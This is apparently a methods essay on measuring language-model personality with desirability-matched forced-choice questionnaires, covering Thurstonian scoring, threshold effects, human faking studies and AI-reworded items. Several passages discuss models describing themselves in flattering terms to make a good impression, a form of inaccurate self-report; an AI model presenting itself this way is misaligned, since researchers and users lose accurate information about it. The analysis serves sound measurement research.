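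Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, had models answer as themselves in a forced-choice format. They prompted six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rank three statements by how similar they were to the model's "nature as an AI". The statements came from a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, which they arranged by hand into five different sets of blocks. They did not tell the models to make a good impression, so the study can't show whether the format reduced faking.

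The same six models had rated the statements' desirability from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the median rating. The published prompt doesn't specify whether the statement describes a person or an AI. Statements in the same block could differ by up to two points, which is about ten times the largest gap in Okada and colleagues' pairs after adjusting for the different scales. A model biased toward desirable answers would often have had a more desirable statement to choose.

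Li and colleagues report that the forced-choice answers were more consistent for five of the six models. The two formats had different consistency indices, however. The forced-choice index measures how often a model ranked two statements in the same order when the block appeared in all six possible arrangements. The Likert index starts at 1 and falls as the average score from positively keyed statements moves away from the average score from reversed negatively keyed ones. The last row of this table adds what a respondent answering at random would get:

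| Model | Forced-choice index | Likert index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .824 | .333 |
| GLM-4 9B | .784 | .853 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .858 | .777 |
| GPT-4o | .923 | .733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .901 | .668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .928 | .701 |
| Random answers (expected) | .66 | Close to 1 |

Random answers do well on the Likert index because both averages fall near the middle of the scale, so comparing the two columns doesn't show which format is more reliable. The Likert column is still useful for seeing how models answer. Llama's .333 means the two averages were about 4.7 points apart on a seven-point scale, so it must have accepted or rejected most statements whichever way they were keyed. Rejecting nearly everything would be understandable for a model asked whether human activities resemble its nature as an AI.

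In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism and extraversion. Extraversion was much lower in the forced-choice format, which Li and colleagues consider closer to what the models are like, since a model has no need for parties or friends. That may be right, but their scoring would tend to produce a low score on some trait anyway. They gave the top-ranked statement one point, the middle one none and the last one minus one, and reversed the signs for negatively keyed statements. When all three statements in a block are desirable, or all three undesirable, the points sum to zero once neuroticism is reversed. Models that favour statements about being careful, kind and calm must then lose points on openness or extraversion, even if they would describe themselves as fairly outgoing when rating each statement separately.

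## What wrong desirability values do to a matched questionnaire

The two statements in each of the 30 pairs in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* differ by at most 0.18 points in desirability for an adult person. Nobody has measured the gaps between the same statements for an AI assistant, and some could be several points wide. A gap is harmless if respondents ignore how their answers look. If they care about looking good, the harm depends mostly on whether they all care equally.

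### Adding desirability to the choice model

The Thurstonian scoring model explains each choice by the respondent's traits. To include the wish to look good, we can add the difference in desirability between the two statements:

*η* = [(*a*_R*θ*_R − *a*_L*θ*_L) + *b*(*s*_R − *s*_L)] / √2.

Here *s* is how desirable the respondent thinks each statement is, and *b* is how much weight it gives to looking good. With a *b* of 0.5, one point of desirability counts as much as half a standard deviation of a trait whose weight is 1. If the two statements are equally desirable, the new term is zero for any *b*, which is why matching works.

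Research on people supports a term of this kind. Schulte and colleagues found that the shift in people's answers to a pair of statements follows the difference in desirability almost perfectly. *Comparing job applicants to non-applicants using an item-level bifactor model* reports a similar pattern for statements rated one at a time. Job applicants scored between 0.73 and 1.06 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on four traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness. In the paper's model, each answer depends on a general evaluative factor as well as on the trait it measures. Statements that depended more on this factor were also more desirable by other measures. The model explained about two thirds of the differences between applicants and non-applicants.

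An invented case shows how large the effect on a pair can be. "I enjoy thinking about things" is on the left and "I pay attention to details" is on the right. Their published values for an adult person are 8.10 and 8.17, so they are practically equal. Suppose that the values for an AI assistant are 5 and 8, because a claim to enjoy something looks doubtful coming from a machine. A respondent with a *b* of zero is equally likely to prefer either statement. Pressure to make a good impression then raises *b* by 0.5, and *η* rises by

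0.5 × 3 / √2 = 1.06.

A shift of 1.06 in *η*, which is in log-odds, multiplies the odds of preferring the statement about details by about 2.9, so an even choice becomes 74 to 26. On the seven-point answer scale, the same shift applies at every boundary between answers. For a person, the gap is 0.07, and the same pressure would change an even choice only to about 51 to 49.

The usual scoring model has no *b*, so it attributes the change to the traits. If both weights are 1, the respondent answers this pair like an honest respondent with 0.75 standard deviations more conscientiousness and 0.75 less openness. The other pairs that measure these traits will reduce the resulting error in the trait estimates, unless those pairs have errors in the same direction.

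### When the thresholds absorb the error

If every respondent has the same *b* and the same view of what is desirable, the desirability term adds the same amount to everyone's *η* on a given pair. The scoring program can add that amount to all six of the pair's thresholds and reproduce the answers exactly, without changing any trait score. The researcher would not notice that the pair was mismatched, and the mismatch would hardly affect comparisons between these respondents.

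The main harm is lost information. If *b* were 2 for everyone, a gap of 3 points would turn an even choice into about 99 to 1. Nearly everyone would prefer the same statement, so the pair would reveal little about their traits.

The thresholds can't absorb differences in *b*. This table uses the pair about thinking and details, with invented values of *b* and equal numbers of answers from each group:

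| Situation | Data used for the thresholds | Shift absorbed | Shift left in the trait scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI respondents have a *b* of 0.3 | These respondents | 0.64 | None |
| *b* is 0 under the honest instruction and 0.5 under the good-impression instruction | Both instructions together | About 0.53 | About −0.53 and +0.53 |
| *b* is 0.1 for one language model and 0.6 for another | Both language models together | About 0.74 | About −0.53 and +0.53 |
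| All AI respondents have a *b* of 0.3 | People, for whom the pair is matched | None | +0.64 for every AI |

Okada and colleagues estimated one set of thresholds per pair from all nine language models and both instructions together, so the thresholds could absorb only the average effect of any mismatch. If a model gave more weight to looking good under the second instruction, the change would appear as a shift in its traits.

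Estimating the thresholds separately for each instruction would not solve this, because it would also remove the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The scoring model sets the average trait level to zero, so the averages under both instructions would be close to zero however much the respondents had faked. Comparing two conditions requires assuming that the pairs work the same way in both, and a desirability gap makes that assumption false as soon as *b* changes.

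Comparisons between language models have the same weakness even when every model gets the honest instruction. Suppose two assistants are equally conscientious, but one has learned to describe itself in the most flattering terms. That assistant will choose the statement about details more often and appear more conscientious. Two assistants with the same *b* can also get different scores because they disagree about what is desirable. One may have learned that an AI should never claim to enjoy anything, while the other treats such claims as harmless.

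Thresholds from human data put an AI's scores on the same scale as people's, but they account for only the human desirability gap, which is close to zero in a pair matched for people. Any AI that gives weight to looking good would then seem more conscientious and less open than a person with the same traits. Testing more AIs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their scores would all be off in the same direction.

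Comparisons between personas are safer. If a researcher gives one language model 50 personas under a single instruction, and *b* is the same for all of them, mismatched pairs don't change which persona appears more conscientious. The model's average level of each trait is much less trustworthy.

### Errors that favour one trait

With enough pairs, unrelated errors in the desirability values partly cancel out. In the published questionnaire, each combination of two traits appears in three pairs. If all pairs are equally informative, indirect comparisons through the other three traits add as much information as another 4.5 pairs, for a total of 7.5.

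Suppose that the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the most pessimistic of the earlier estimates for human values, and that *b* rises by 0.5. Each pair then typically shifts by as much as a trait difference of 0.65 standard deviations would shift it. If the errors are unrelated and all the weights are 1, the typical false difference between two traits is

0.65 / √7.5 = 0.24 standard deviations.

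Four times as many pairs would halve this to 0.12.

If the errors instead favour conscientiousness by 1.3 points in every pair that includes it, its score rises by 0.65 standard deviations relative to each of the other traits. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't reduce this bias.

Groups of people can differ in how desirable they find a whole trait. Diers found that Hungarian students rated statements about order more favourably than North American students did, and warned against assuming that the needs a group rates as desirable are also strong in that group. A questionnaire matched on North American desirability values would make that mistake likely, because Hungarians who wanted to look good would choose the statements about order and appear to have a strong need for it.

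Something similar could easily happen with an AI. Statements about careful work probably remain desirable for an AI, but many extraversion statements presuppose a social life, and some openness statements claim enjoyment or a vivid imagination. An AI trying to look good would then appear conscientious, introverted and not very open. Mismatched statements could have contributed to the low extraversion scores in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, though the scoring method and the models' real characteristics are also plausible causes.

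These distortions are easy to miss in an average over traits. Once neuroticism is reversed, both statements in every published pair are keyed in the same direction, so an increase in one trait's score comes with a decrease in another's. In the example with a consistent error, conscientiousness would rise by about 0.52 standard deviations and the other four traits would each fall by 0.13, so the average change would be zero. Researchers therefore need to report the shift for each trait separately.

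### What happens when people compare statements

In *Spotting the "ideal" personality response* (2021), Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues tested whether people can tell which answer to a forced-choice block would look best. They varied how closely the statements in each block were matched in desirability and which job the applicant was supposed to want, then measured how much 436 respondents agreed on the ideal answer. If the statements in a block were equally desirable, respondents would have no shared reason to prefer any of them.

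Respondents agreed slightly on the ideal answer even in the most closely matched blocks, and noticeably more when the matching was poorer. The desirability of the statements also differed between jobs, even in closely matched blocks. Changing the job is the nearest human parallel to changing the target from a person to an AI. Two jobs for human applicants presumably have more in common than a person and a chatbot do, so close matching for an adult gives little assurance of close matching for an AI.

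Part of the remaining agreement may come from seeing the statements together. *Social Desirability as a Variable in the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule* (Corah, Feldman and colleagues, 1958) examined Edwards's questionnaire of matched pairs and found that statements with similar values when rated separately could differ in desirability when people compared them directly. "I respect others" and "I remain calm under pressure" both have a value of 9.00, the top of the scale, but someone choosing between them may still think one makes a better impression.

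Imperfect matching can still be worthwhile. Stricker (1963) reviewed a decade of research on Edwards's questionnaire in *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule* and concluded that the questionnaire had reduced the influence of desirable responding. But he found little justification for assuming that its scales measured the needs they were named after.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, tested how much matching matters by building four questionnaires from the same 60 statements. The statements measure six traits, which resemble the Big Five plus honesty-humility. Each questionnaire has 20 blocks of three statements, and respondents choose the statements most and least like them in each block. The questionnaires differ in how closely the statements within each block are matched for desirability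 and in how many blocks have mixed keying.

The researchers analysed honest answers from 2,147 people, who each completed one of the four versions and then rated the same statements on a Likert scale. Three months later, 1,177 of them answered again as if applying for their dream job. To make this more realistic, the researchers had them name the organisation and position and explain why they wanted the job.

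| Version | Blocks with mixed keying | Average desirability gap (scale of 1 to 5) | Correlation with honest Likert scores | Rise in scores when applying, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 20 | 0.34 | .81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 of 20 | 0.37 | .91 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 0.86 | .94 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 12 of 20 | 1.09 | .94 | 0.70 |
| Likert | – | – | – | 0.47 |

The gap is the largest difference within each block, averaged over the 20 blocks. The last two columns are averages over the six traits, corrected for unreliability.

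Scores on version 4, the worst-matched version, rose more than scores on the Likert scale, probably because the better answer is more obvious when a good statement appears beside a bad one than when people rate the two separately. Version 4 also did worse than version 1 at keeping people in the same order. The average correlation between honest and applicant scores was .71 for version 4 and .81 for version 1. A forced-choice questionnaire with badly wrong desirability values could therefore be easier to fake than the Likert questionnaire it replaces.

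An average gap of 1.09 equals about 2.2 points on the nine-point scale. We don't know whether the published pairs would differ by that much for an AI, and the effect would look different if they did. The large gaps in version 4 come mostly from mixed keying, which lets applicants raise all their scores at once. In pairs with equal keying, a wrong desirability value raises one trait at the expense of another.

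The results also give some reason not to make the gaps as small as possible. Scores on versions 2 and 3 rose by almost the same amount, although the average gap in version 3 was more than twice as large. The closely matched version 1 was the hardest to fake, but it agreed least with the Likert scores. Its pattern of correlations with outcomes such as job satisfaction and well-being was also less similar to the Likert pattern than version 4's was (.54 compared with .96, where 1 is a perfect match). Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend mixed keying in up to about 30 per cent of blocks, with statements that are only moderately good or bad.

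That compromise might be easier to reach for an AI. If raters consider "I don't talk a lot" desirable in an assistant, this statement, which indicates low extraversion, could be paired with an equally desirable one that indicates high conscientiousness. The matched pair would also help measure the overall level of the two traits. Nobody can tell how many such pairs exist until the statements have desirability values for an AI.

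### Repairing the pairs

The most direct remedy is to have the statements rated again for how desirable they are in an AI assistant and to run the selection program with the new values. The program could probably replace many mismatched pairs without new statements. Okada and colleagues advise new ratings for other languages, cultures and domains. Similarly, for hiring, Li, Zhang and colleagues recommend general desirability ratings for a questionnaire that covers many jobs and job-specific ratings for one that covers a single job. By the same reasoning, a questionnaire for coding agents may need different values from one for companion chatbots.

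New human ratings will work only if the AI respondents have similar views of what looks good, because *s* in the choice model is the respondent's own view. A researcher can test this by having language models answer the questionnaire as AI assistants, under both the honest and the good-impression instructions. If the new values are right for these respondents, the good-impression instructions should shift answers to each pair towards the statement with the higher value, and the shift should be larger when the gap is larger. The published questionnaire would be useful for this test because its pairs probably have a range of gaps for an AI, whereas a perfectly matched questionnaire would show no shift for any *b*.

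Rating the two statements together addresses the problem that Corah and colleagues found. Raters would see both statements and say which would make a better impression if an AI assistant said it about itself, and by how much. With 400 raters, the standard error of an even split is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 57 to 43 preference fairly reliably. Raters need to say by how much because an even split can mean either that everyone sees the statements as equal or that two camps have strong, opposite preferences.

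Rating all 3,800 possible pairs this way would be far too much work. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using single ratings to build a first version, having people rate the statements again within their blocks, and rebuilding any block whose gap is too large. For the published questionnaire, the first check would need only 30 judgments from each rater. That seems like little work for finding mismatched pairs, although each replacement pair needs its own check.

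Items that divide raters are harder to fix. Suppose half the language models rate "I feel others' emotions" as a 2 for desirability in an AI, half rate it as an 8, and all of them rate the other statement in the pair as a 5. The average gap is then zero, so the thresholds can't correct for the disagreement. With a *b* of 0.5 and otherwise even choices, the models that rate the statement about emotions as an 8 choose it 74 per cent of the time, and the others choose it 26 per cent of the time. This would appear in the scores as a difference in agreeableness.

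Dropping the items that raters disagree on removes this error but may narrow what the questionnaire measures. Many neuroticism items, and some agreeableness items, describe feelings that some people consider desirable in an AI and others don't. Without these items, a neuroticism scale might consist mostly of statements about staying calm under pressure.

A less drastic option is to pair items that divide raters in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a method that matches statements by how closely each rater's judgments of them agree, instead of by their average ratings. If the people who dislike "I feel others' emotions" in an AI dislike "I get excited by new ideas" equally, and the people who like one like the other just as much, the pair is matched for both groups. This requires the same people to rate both statements, and it won't help if language models' judgments divide differently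 from people's.

Neutral rewording is meant to remove the desirability from each statement. Wu and Yang (2025), in *Automated Item Neutralization for Non-Cognitive Scales*, had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in less evaluative language. "Am the life of the party" became "Often take an active role in group conversations", and "Have a rich vocabulary" became "Know and use a variety of words". They analysed answers from 200 people, half using the original version and half the reworded one. Everyone also completed a short form of the Marlowe–Crowne scale, so they could check whether rewording weakened each item's correlation with desirable responding.

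Wu and Yang report that the correlation changed significantly for six of the 50 items, falling for five and rising for one, but their tables show only five significant changes, four falls and one rise. The rise was for "Insult people", which had been reworded as "Sometimes say things that others might find rude". About two or three significant changes would be expected by chance at the 5 per cent level, and only one change, for an extraversion item, remained significant after correction for 50 tests. With 100 people per version, the study could easily have missed smaller improvements.

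Rewording also changed the scales' internal consistency, which rose from .73 to .79 for conscientiousness but fell from .67 to .59 for agreeableness and from .78 to .66 for openness. Both versions kept the five-factor structure, but the relations between items and traits differed enough that scores from one version can't be compared directly with scores from the other. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a critical review, finds that many methods of preventing faking, including neutral items and forced choice, involve practical or psychometric trade-offs.

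Wording that is neutral for a person may not be for an AI. In the same study, o3 changed "Don't mind being the center of attention" to "Feel fine when attention is on me", which sounds more modest from a person but has an AI claim to feel something. The rewording "Often take an active role in group conversations" is probably an improvement for both, since a chatbot can take part in a group conversation but can't go to a party. Reworded items therefore need new ratings for an AI before they are used in matched pairs. Rewording is most useful for items that no longer make sense, or for traits that have too few statements left to match.
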